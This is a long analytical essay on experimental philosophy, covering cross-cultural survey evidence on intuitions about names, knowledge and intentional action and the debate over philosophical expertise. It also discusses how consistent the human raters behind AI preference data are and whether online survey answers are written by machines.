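The two groups may have interpreted the question differently rather than disagreed about names. If someone mistakes a stranger across the street for Anna and says "Anna has a new coat", the name belongs to Anna, but in one sense the speaker is talking about the stranger. Philosophers distinguish *semantic reference*, what the name stands for in the language, from *speaker's reference*, the person the speaker has in mind. Machery and colleagues had asked whom John "is talking about", which could mean either. John thinks of Gödel as the man who proved the theorem, so a student who thinks the question is about the person John has in mind might choose Schmidt, while agreeing with Kripke that the name stands for Gödel.

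Sytsma and Livengood (2011) ran experiments to show that the question was ambiguous and that the ambiguity affected Western participants' answers. They concluded that the existing evidence did not establish a cultural difference in judgements about reference. Machery and others have defended the original interpretation, and critics have rejected their replies. The original article had already conceded that the wording might prompt different interpretations in the two groups.

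Ambiguity by itself would not produce a gap between groups. If a third of the students in each place misread the question in the same way, the measured level of agreement with Kripke would be wrong in both places, but two groups with the same views would still give the same answers. The objection works only if students in Hong Kong read the question differently from students in New Jersey. The Jonah stories give this claim only weak support. Someone inclined to answer from the speaker's point of view should say that the German schoolchildren are talking about their imaginary warrior, and the Hong Kong students did not say this more often. But a general cultural preference for descriptivism should also have made that answer more common in Hong Kong, so the Jonah result is hard for either explanation to account for.

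The surviving difference therefore supports only the claim that groups of students in different places answer one kind of question about names differently. The evidence does not yet show that names work differently in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers hold a different implicit theory of reference.

### Two ways of generalising from too few people

Philosophers had generalised from their own intuitions. A profession is an unusual convenience sample, because its members choose to join it and their teachers decide who stays. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that philosophy courses either teach students to have the standard intuitions or weed out those who lack them. In either case, agreement among philosophers would be weak evidence about anyone else. At Rutgers, a quarter of the Western students disagreed with the standard view of the Buick case, and in Machery and colleagues' study more than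 four in ten of the Western students' answers went against Kripke's view. Philosophers may discount these results by appealing to their profession's greater expertise, but they can then no longer claim that everyone shares their intuitions.

The evidence that philosophical training changes the answers is limited. Nagel and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of students who had taken a philosophy course and those who had not. However, most of the first group had taken only one course, so they can't represent people with doctorates.

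The first critics then made the opposite leap, from small groups of students to whole cultures. They generalised from 23 undergraduates in New Jersey to East Asians, and concluded from 41 students at one university that intuitions vary "from culture to culture". Machery and colleagues recognised that "East Asian" and "Western" are crude labels, but replied that a finer classification should give even stronger results, since a crude one mixes people who differ. This holds only if culture caused the gap. Two classrooms on different continents also differ in how the universities select students, what those students have studied and how they use English, and any of these could produce a significant difference.

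The Buick experiment led its readers to believe in a difference that larger samples failed to find, while the Gödel experiment, with groups of similar size, found a difference that later researchers mostly found again. In 2004, nobody could have told from the original data which difference would replicate, since both experiments had significant results, a prediction from the same theory and a few dozen students.

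### Replication projects and surveys across countries

Cova's project, *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (published online in 2018), repeated 40 published studies and reproduced about 70% of the findings. According to an analysis presented in Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, experiments that changed the content of a story usually replicated, while studies that compared different people or varied the surrounding circumstances often failed to. A critic quoted in the same post calls the analysis misleading. Kim and Yuan had earlier calculated from a list of replications that 85% of studies claiming a demographic effect failed to replicate, compared with 14% of the rest.

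These failures are a good reason to distrust a newly reported difference between groups, but they are weaker evidence that groups are alike. Researchers who compare ethnic groups within one class often have only 20 or 30 people in the smaller group, and samples of that size give unreliable results whether or not a real difference exists.

The *Geography of Philosophy Project* set out to replace such comparisons with surveys planned jointly by researchers in different countries. According to Daily Nous' *The Geography of Philosophy Project* (2018), the John Templeton Foundation gave the project $2.6 million to study how people think about knowledge, understanding and wisdom. Machery and Stich led it with Clark Barrett, who had led the comparison of intentions and excuses in ten societies. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, describes a plan for more than 100 researchers at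 ten sites, including Morocco, Peru, Slovakia and South Africa. They were to adapt a shared set of questions to each culture. This should make people less likely to misunderstand a foreign story, but the more the researchers adapt a question, the harder it is to compare the answers.

The project began without a hypothesis, Machery explains in the University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*. In the earlier experiments, researchers had looked for differences that a theory led them to expect. In a study of wisdom by 34 of the project's researchers, the main features that make a person seem wise were largely the same across cultures, according to The Conversation's *What Makes a Person Seem Wise?*. The study concerns how people judge others' character, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about Gettier cases.

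The newest comparison of judgements about knowledge covers 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages and including indigenous groups that nobody had tested before. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) examines whether people demand more evidence for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. When participants were told how much evidence a person had and asked whether that person knew, the consequences made no detectable difference in any culture. The consequences did matter when participants were asked how much evidence the person would have to collect before knowing. The same people's answers therefore support opposite conclusions about knowledge, depending on which question a researcher chooses. A survey with only one of these questions could have found agreement across all 17 populations and still missed that the effect depends on the question.

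Recent evidence has also weakened the theory behind both of the original experiments, Nisbett's contrast between Western and East Asian styles of thought. In July 2026, the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) reported that researchers testing the contrast had found no clear proof of it. This result does not undo the replications of the Gödel difference, since a difference can be real even if the theory that predicted it is wrong. But it removes much of the reason to expect the difference to extend from students in Hong Kong to East Asians in general, or from this story to other questions about language.

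## The dispute over what these surveys show about philosophical intuitions

Philosophers care about surveys like those on Bob's Buick and on Gödel and Schmidt mainly because some experimental philosophers use them to argue against the method of cases. Their argument from variation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for or against theories.
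2. These intuitions vary with traits such as culture, age or personality, which have nothing to do with whether the intuitions are true.
3. Judgements that vary in this way are unreliable evidence.
4. So philosophers rely on unreliable evidence.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose that people born in Lisbon read a thermometer as showing 20 degrees, and people born in Oslo read the same thermometer as showing 15. Birthplace makes no difference to the temperature of the room, so at least one group is wrong. Someone who knows only that he was born in Lisbon has no reason to trust his own reading over the Oslo group's.

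Edouard Machery, who led the Gödel study, argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers should suspend judgement about most of the situations their thought experiments describe. His critics dispute each of the three premises, and some deny that surveys of students apply to trained philosophers.

### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), reject the first premise. They hold that philosophers support their verdicts on cases with arguments. Sękowski writes in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases* that Deutsch thinks further arguments, not intuitions, justify the key premise about a Gettier case.

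For the stopped clock, such an argument might be that the woman would have believed it was three o'clock whatever the time was, so she was right only by coincidence, and a belief that is right only by coincidence is not knowledge. If this is a good argument, it doesn't matter how many students at Rutgers accept its conclusion, just as a poll of students has no bearing on a proof in geometry.

Many philosophers do argue in this way, but the same problem arises for their premises. The argument about the clock assumes that coincidence rules out knowledge. A philosopher who defends that assumption by pointing to other cases is relying on verdicts about those cases. One who finds it obvious is relying on an intuition about a general principle, and researchers can survey people about principles too.

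Deutsch could answer that arguments in every subject have to stop somewhere. They do, but learning that many careful readers reject a stopping point is still a reason to look at it again. Deutsch's objection works best where a philosopher can support a verdict with something other than further verdicts. Machery's argument also doesn't depend on the word "intuition", since it applies to any judgement about a case that a philosopher uses as a premise.

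### Thirty studies against a hundred

The second premise has caused the longest dispute. In his 2019 article, Knobe cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in total, to support the claim that patterns of intuition found in one group usually appear in others. They included studies of other cultures, studies of young children, and replications of earlier work that had reported differences between groups.

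One of Knobe's main examples is an effect he discovered himself. When people read about someone who knowingly causes a side effect he doesn't care about, they are more likely to say he caused it intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen told children aged three to five about Andy, who brings home a frog. Some heard that he knows it will make his friend Janine happy, others that he knows it will upset her, and all heard that he doesn't care. When asked whether Andy cares, most three-year-olds said yes, although the experimenter had just told them he doesn't. Four-year-olds understood that he doesn't care, and they were already more inclined to say he upset Janine intentionally than to say he made her happy intentionally.

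Parents are unlikely to have taught four-year-olds a view about side effects. Knobe suggests that some intuitions may have an innate basis, though only as a hypothesis to investigate. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, extends the claim from groups to situations, arguing that people's answers also change surprisingly little when, for example, researchers make some of them feel disgust first. He admits that he would have predicted large effects in every one of these experiments and cannot explain their absence.

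Machery and Stephen Stich accused Knobe of picking studies that suited him. Their 2019 draft reply, announced in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, listed 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that reported demographic differences. The published version, *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery 2021), listed 100. Knobe cited only four of the papers containing these studies, and he mentioned none of the ten studies that reported group differences in the side-effect effect.

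Stich and Machery give a total of over 40 million participants but warn that it is misleading, because three studies account for nearly all of it. The other 97 studies together have just over 93,000 participants. They list the largest study, the Moral Machine, at 39.6 million, but that is the number of decisions its visitors made, and a single visitor could make many.

These totals can't show how often intuitions differ, because neither list is a fair sample of the research. Stich and Machery's list includes only studies that reported a difference, so it would have looked much the same whether such studies were common or rare. If researchers made 2,000 comparisons between groups that did not differ, about 100 would be statistically significant by chance. Many of the listed differences are surely real, but the list doesn't show how many comparisons found nothing. It also counts experiments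 separately, so one paper on moral judgement among Mayans supplies five entries, each with 30 or 31 participants.

Both sides cite some of the same work as support. Knobe cites Kim and Yuan's repetition of the Buick experiment as evidence that cultures agree, while Stich and Machery cite a footnote in the same article as evidence of a cultural difference. Their list also includes, as evidence of a gender difference, a web survey whose title describes moral intuitions as robust across gender, education, politics and religion.

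A study by Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias, which Knobe describes, is better evidence about how common differences in intuition are. They tested 14 cases in which other researchers had suggested that men and women differ, so they could not choose cases by their results. They found a difference in only one, a story about whether someone can know that she is not a brain in a vat. That is a low rate for cases in which someone expected a difference. However, the study covers only gender and could have missed small differences.

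Stich and Machery use "demographic" broadly, to include personality, styles of thinking and working memory. Knobe replies that he never denied that these matter. The broad use is fair for the argument from variation, because a person's extraversion has no more to do with the truth about knowledge than their birthplace does.

They also point out that the failed replications Knobe cites concern experiments from just two provocative papers, which critics had a special motive to test. As far as they know, nobody has published an attempt to replicate the studies he cites on people from other cultures and on children. That claim seems too strong, because Knobe cites three later articles that repeated and extended the frog experiment, and a larger survey that did the same for the Gettier result. The *Registered Replication Report* also found the Gettier result across 19 regions.

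### The same pattern at different levels

Knobe's main answer to the list is that two groups can differ significantly and still show the same pattern. He sets this out in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that researchers take the side-effect stories to two towns:

| Town | Say the harm was intentional | Say the help was intentional | Gap |
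| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northtown | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Southtown | 45% | 10% | 35 points |

Knobe, and Stich and Machery, could all cite this study accurately. Knobe could point out that people in both towns are much more willing to call a harm intentional than a benefit, while Stich and Machery could point out that the towns' answers about the harm differ by 35 points.

Which of the two results matters more depends on what a philosopher wants to claim. The results from both towns support the effect claim that moral considerations influence whether people call an act intentional. But most people in Southtown would reject the level claim "We would say that he caused the harm intentionally." The method of cases usually requires level claims, because a theory of knowledge or action implies a verdict on a single case rather than a difference between two versions of it. Many of Knobe's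 most striking examples are effects, so they support less of philosophers' practice than they seem to.

Sometimes even the effect does not recur. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat told people in several cultures a story about a company executive or, in places such as Samoa and Vanuatu, a high chief. In some cultures the pattern reversed, and people were more likely to call the help intentional than the harm. The researchers suspected that participants were deferring to chiefs, so they gave Samoan and Ni-Vanuatu participants the same story about a commoner. Far fewer called the help intentional. They concluded that the cultures probably share basic criteria for acting intentionally but regard chiefs differently.

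This is good support for Knobe's view about the concept of intentional action. It is less reassuring to philosophers who need a verdict on a story as written, because they may not know which detail readers elsewhere will treat the way those readers treated the chief.

Some of Knobe's evidence does concern levels. Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 21 places. Some participants read about a *deterministic* universe, in which earlier events fix everything that happens, and said whether a person there could have free will. In Knobe's analysis, 47% said yes and 53% said no, and the split did not differ significantly between world regions. The project did find a cultural difference in answers about another kind of case, in which someone acts on his own decision but could not have done otherwise.

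Knobe suggests why people might agree more in some areas than in others. Parents talk to their children about morality and religion, and so may pass on their culture's views. They hardly ever discuss whether determinism rules out free will. If he is right, intuitions about knowledge should vary less than moral ones, and evidence that people agree about knowledge would not show that they agree about morality.

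### Disagreement and unreliability

An even split that recurs around the world counts as stability, but it is still a problem for the use of intuitions. If the question about determinism has one right answer, about half of the participants in every region got it wrong. Knobe accepts that people are often mistaken, but denies that culture explains the disagreement.

Surveys about names give a similar result. Knobe pooled the data from van Dongen and colleagues' meta-analysis. Across all the stories, 56% of Western participants' answers and 45% of Asian participants' answers agreed with Kripke's theory. On these figures, two answers picked at random from Western participants will conflict 49% of the time, compared with 51% for one answer from each group. Almost all the disagreement is therefore within each group.

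This weakens the link between the second and third premises. If two equally large groups differ by 11 percentage points and there is one right answer, the difference alone guarantees only that 5.5% of people are wrong, as when everyone in one group is right and 89% of the other are. But if 56% of one group and 45% of the other choose the same answer, at least 49.5% of all answers are wrong, whichever theory of names is correct. The strongest evidence of unreliability in these surveys is the overall split, which would be just as troubling if all the respondents came from one group.

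Both calculations assume that everyone is answering the same question. If two groups use "know" in different senses, each may be right about its own sense, but a philosopher who consulted only one group would have learned about only one of several concepts of knowledge.

Variation is also compatible with one group being right. Colour-blind people disagree with others about which apples are red, but this gives the others no reason to doubt their eyes, because anyone can check colour vision with tests that do not rely on the disputed judgements. Philosophers have no such independent check on who is right about the stopped clock. Without one, agreement does not prove that an intuition is true either. Knobe observes that if an intuition is innate, it may be a side effect of a mental mechanism that exists for another purpose.

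### Whether philosophers are better judges

Most participants in these surveys were not philosophers. According to the *expertise defence*, philosophical training improves people's judgement of cases, much as legal training improves their reading of contracts. If so, variation in untrained people's judgements casts little doubt on philosophers' intuitions.

Philosophers judge some cases differently from other people. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman put a Gettier case to 950 professors at 11 universities in the United States and Canada, and to 224 people without advanced degrees. The 75 philosophers in the study were less willing to attribute knowledge than either the other academics or the public. A second survey, with 129 philosophers, used a story that raises the possibility of error, and the philosophers again judged differently. Stich and Machery treat this as an especially important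 demographic difference, and Knobe concedes that he had overlooked the point.

A defender of expertise would also expect these results, since experts ought to differ from beginners. Either better judgement or years of hearing colleagues repeat the same verdicts would produce such a gap. Starmans and Friedman themselves raise the possibility of an "echo chamber".

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by testing philosophers for errors that anyone would recognise as errors. The order in which someone reads two moral dilemmas, for instance, does not change what is right in either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012, and again in 2015, that order influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements, as it does other people's. The 2015 study also found framing effects. In the standard framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme that will save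 200 of them sounds better than one under which 400 will die, although the outcomes are identical.

In other tests, philosophers did better than other people. Guido Löhr found that they answered different versions of a thought experiment about a pleasure machine more consistently. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier found that people with doctorates in philosophy were better at identifying which details of a case matter, though the advantage was small. Training may therefore help philosophers read a case carefully but not protect their judgement of it from irrelevant influences.

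The evidence on personality is mixed as well. Among both philosophers and the public, extraverts are more inclined to think people can be free in a deterministic universe. But when Yaden and Anderson compared philosophers' personalities with their stated positions on a range of philosophical questions, they found almost no connection, perhaps because philosophers' settled positions depend on much more than their first reaction to a case.

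All these studies compare different people at one moment, so they can't show whether training changed anyone's mind. Researchers at the University of Warsaw instead followed 226 undergraduates, some studying philosophy and others cognitive science, and gave them the same ten cases up to seven times, at the start of each of six semesters and once more after the degree. They scored each answer from −5 to +5, combining the verdict with the student's confidence in it.

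At the start of the semester, the philosophy students and the cognitive science students gave similar answers to the Gettier case. By the end, the philosophy students, who had discussed such cases in class, had moved 2.26 points further towards denying knowledge than the cognitive science students had. A similar change occurred for a related story the course also covered, in which someone looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones.

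A general skill at judging cases should have changed the philosophy students' answers to other stories about knowledge too. But their answers hardly changed for a story like that of Charles, whose rewired brain always estimates the temperature correctly. As far as the researchers knew, the course did not cover this story. Across all ten cases, the changes did not extend across a whole area of philosophy, and some did not last. The researchers concluded that students had probably learned the accepted answers to particular cases, not a skill they could apply to new ones.

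Students whose first answers went against the accepted view were not significantly more likely to leave the study. This is some evidence against the idea that philosophy courses weed out dissenters, but the groups were small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

The temperature story is also a weaker contrast than it first appears, because the gap between the two groups changed by about as much as it had for the Gettier case. This was mainly because the cognitive science students moved 1.67 points towards attributing knowledge, and such a large shift in the comparison group makes the changes harder to interpret. These students also took some philosophy courses, and all the participants came from one university.

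A defender of expertise could add that undergraduates are not professionals, and that a student who sees why luck matters in a Gettier case has learned something. Both points may be true, but the defence needs expertise to improve people's judgement of unfamiliar cases, and learning the answer to one case does not yet do that.

### Philosophers as a sample

The expertise defence also relies on a narrow group to represent good judgement in general. Academic philosophers have all spent years in the same kind of training, and Stich and Machery observe that most are white men from WEIRD societies. Such a narrow group would be acceptable for a claim about what knowledge really is if its members were good judges, just as a few trained surveyors can measure a field better than a crowd can. It would still be too narrow to support a claim about what people in general think.

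But agreement among people with the same training is worth less than it seems. Suppose that 500 philosophers rate how clearly a case counts as knowledge, and that shared teaching makes their errors correlate at 0.2. The number of independent judges who would give an equally precise average is

500 / (1 + 499 × 0.2) ≈ 5.

The correlation is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, but the example shows how a modest common influence can reduce a profession's agreement to the equivalent of a few independent opinions. Adding more philosophers with the same training would add little evidence.

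Stich and Machery also claim that philosophers' intuitions are often outliers. They cite Rose and colleagues, who asked 3,530 people in 19 countries whether someone in a story knows something. The participants' answers hardly depended on how serious a mistake would be, although many leading philosophers have long held that this matters. But the seriousness of a mistake did affect answers in the survey of 17 populations when the question was put differently, so philosophers may have noticed something that most people also accept. Stich and Machery acknowledge that, for most of the studies on their list of such disagreements, they rely on an impression of what philosophers think, because few researchers have asked them.

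### Suspending judgement

Machery proposes suspending judgement about most philosophical cases, but the surveys better support deciding case by case. People are so divided about determinism and the reference of names that one person's intuition is weak evidence, whatever their culture. Both groups at Yale largely agreed about the Buick story, and nothing in that result suggests that either group judged badly.

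Someone who shares Machery's view can reply that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which kind of case they have invented. Knobe repeatedly predicted large differences that did not appear, which gives this reply some support. On this view, a philosopher should withhold judgement about a new case until others have judged it independently. This demands less than giving up on cases altogether, and a survey could sometimes provide those judgements, though wide agreement would not prove the verdict true.

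Another objection is that the argument may apply too widely. People's views about slavery and the rights of women have also varied with time and place, yet few philosophers would suspend judgement about either. Machery tries to avoid this result by limiting his conclusion to the unusual situations typical of philosophical thought experiments, in which features that normally occur together do not. A working clock usually gives both a good reason to believe that it is three o'clock and a reliable link to the time, whereas the stopped clock gives only the reason.

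The limit is plausible for thought experiments about stopped clocks and rewired brains, but it is harder to apply in ethics, where a test case may be as ordinary as a broken promise. Machery's argument gives less reason to suspend judgement about ordinary cases, even if people's verdicts on them vary just as much.

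## Tests of whether an answer is a stable judgement

Meng's formula for the error of a sample holds only if the recorded answers are people's real answers. Even if a statistics office drew a perfect random sample and everyone replied, it could still mismeasure opinion if many respondents had no view and picked an answer anyway.

Suppose 60% of adults have a settled view about a moral case, and 80% of them would say yes. The other 40% have no view and choose at random. The survey will record 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% yes, when in fact 48% of adults think the answer is yes and 12% think it is no. Random answers also make effects look smaller. If a change to the story lowers the yes share by 30 points among people with a view, the survey will show a drop of 18.

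### Missing views and improvised ones

Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, whose 1964 study compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, earlier and later answers correlated weakly, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion.

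A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone puts together while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this process in 1995. One example is the framing effect in the problem of the 600 people threatened by a disease. In another, people choose A over B but score B higher when they rate each on a scale. These answers are not random, but a different question about the same thing would have produced different ones.

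Researchers can test for both by repeating a question, rewording it or changing what comes before it. Repetition is the most direct test for non-attitudes. In the example above, people with a view give the same answer twice, and people without one match their first answer half the time, so 80% of all pairs of answers agree. From the 20% that disagree, a researcher can infer that 40% of the sample were guessing, and then calculate that 80% of the rest said yes. This assumes that people with a view never answer by mistake or change their minds, and that guessers do not remember their first guess. Guessers are more likely to remember if the question is repeated within minutes, while views are more likely to have changed if it is repeated months later.

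Researchers usually test for effects of wording and order by giving different versions of a question to different people and comparing the averages. People who answer at random would pass such a test, because about half would say yes to each version. A stable average therefore doesn't show that individuals have stable views. This matters for questions that divide people evenly, such as whether anyone could be free in a deterministic universe, because guessing would produce a similar split. However, answers to that question are linked to extraversion, which suggests that not everyone was guessing.

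None of these tests detects a rater who consistently misreads a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently while judging different things.

### One story read after another

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, tested whether the order in which people read cases affects their judgements about the story of Charles, whose rewired brain always estimates the temperature correctly. The story is a version of "Truetemp", a case the philosopher Keith Lehrer used against *reliabilism*, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. Charles's estimates are reliable, so if he does not know the temperature, the theory is wrong.

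Swain and colleagues asked undergraduates to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when they read his story first. It fell to 2.4 when they had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemist learns from a leading journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas. It rose to 3.2 after a clear case of non-knowledge, the man with a "special feeling" about a coin. If this result held up, a reader's verdict on reliabilism would depend partly on which examples they had read beforehand.

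FORRT's *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Ziółkowski, that found no order effect. Another team later ran three larger experiments online. The second repeated a yes/no version that had also shown an order effect among students. The third used nearly the original wording of Lehrer's case, in which a surgeon implants a thermometer in Charles's head.

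| Participants | Answers | Charles's story alone | After clear knowledge | After clear non-knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,626 | average from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| 740 (including a fourth group) | share who say he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| 555 | share who say he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

A clear case of knowledge made almost no difference in any of the three experiments. The results for non-knowledge were less consistent, with a rise of 18 points in the second experiment and a statistically non-significant rise of 8 points in the third. The researchers therefore suspected that the second result was a false positive. But each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so both are compatible with a true rise of around 13 points when people have to say yes or no. With the five-point scale and a much larger sample, the effect did not appear.

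Order therefore probably has little influence on average judgements of the Truetemp case, which fits Knobe's view that intuitions are stable across situations. The evidence for order effects is stronger for moral dilemmas, where they appear even among philosophers. In the yes/no experiments, the version of the story made a larger difference than the order. In the falling-rock version, 39% said that Charles knows the temperature, compared with 61% in the surgery version, so any claim about how many people attribute knowledge to him needs to include the version.

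### Repeated and reworded questions for AI raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should check whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine them. They analysed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers in conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) drew on 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

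Ghafouri and colleagues first used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The measure is loose, however, because the rater had seen the same chatbot answer twice in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, the answers differed, so different scores don't show that the rater was inconsistent.

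Under the strictest comparison, there are 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same message. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view.

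These labels rest on the researchers' judgement of what people could have a preference about. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they labelled all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases because raters had answered them inconsistently, so the sample does not show how often raters contradict themselves.

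For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms requests that seemed to mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair consisted of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

Such swings matter for a level claim only if they don't cancel out. For a pair about finding security flaws in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, a similar share did so, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would not remove this 15-point difference. Either the wording swayed raters in the same direction, or raters saw a real difference between requests that the researcher had judged equivalent.

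The same distinction matters for training. Suppose that people with a view prefer answer B to answer A 88% of the time, so the reward model scores B two points higher. If 40% of the labels are random, the recorded share falls to 73% and the lead to about one point, but B still scores higher. A bias that pushes most raters toward A could put A ahead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might have such an effect, though they have not yet tested this.

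### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out the least consistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

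inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or missing preferences, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that differed in harm. If a rater gives five requests about privacy scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the variance is 800. If random sets of her scores have an average variance of 900, her ratio is 0.89. Another rater with the same average for random sets gives all five requests 90 and has a ratio of 0. The first rater counts as far less consistent, though she may have noticed that some requests were worse than others. Nobody in this analysis rated the same request twice, so it does not show whether raters would repeat their scores.

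The headline figures also need correcting, because 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels drawn from only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and panels drawn from only the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Because most of the requests were borderline, dropping half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, so only changes beyond that number can be attributed to selecting raters by consistency.

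Filtering out inconsistent raters may still make the pool less representative, even if the remaining raters resemble the original pool on recorded traits. They probably would, because gender, age, education, politics and the other recorded traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters saw slightly less harm, but the recorded traits, including psychological ones, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

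But a pool can match on all these traits and still give different answers, as Neyman showed with the Italian districts. The inconsistency ratio correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score, so the filter mostly removes lenient raters. If those raters were guessing, removing them leaves the people who have a view, and any claim about the level of the ratings should be limited to those people. If they were making finer distinctions, the filter discards real disagreement. Asking them some of the same questions again would help show which is true.

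Checking whether raters give the same answer twice need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters based on the results would produce a better reward model.

### Whether a person answered

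Researchers who recruit online also have to ask whether participants wrote their own answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for written answers, and the share may be much lower for a task that takes one click.

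Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported finding machine-written ones. The most common signs, each mentioned by 28 of the 44, were a style typical of chatbots and unusually fast completion. Only five had used automated detection tools. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions such as warnings or attention checks. Six of the 44 kept suspect answers in their data and treated them no differently from the rest.

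The survey shows that researchers are familiar with the problem, but it doesn't measure what share of answers is affected. The 155 researchers were themselves volunteers, recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails, and those who had encountered the problem may have been more willing to reply. Others may have overlooked machine-written answers in their own data. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

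A program can also complete an entire survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent whose answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. His experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

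Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as likely to contain machine-written text, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. If 16% of a sample were machines that all answered yes, and people were evenly divided, the survey would record 58% yes. At 1%, it would record 50.5%. The choice of company may therefore matter more than the average rate across the industry.

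Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, developed the tool and funded the study. The tool correctly identified all 125 surveys in one test, but its error rate on surveys of that kind could still be about 2%. It may perform worse on other kinds of automated answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later articles overstate the danger and conflate different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

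Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from machine-assisted ones in crowdsourced text. A preference label offers even less to examine, because it records only which answer the rater chose. Consistent choices do not show that a person made them either, since software can give the same answer every time.

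## Who rates AI answers, and what the raters stand for

Finding out whose judgement a reward model summarises depends on what the developer publishes about its raters. Research teams at OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fairly detailed account in 2022.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

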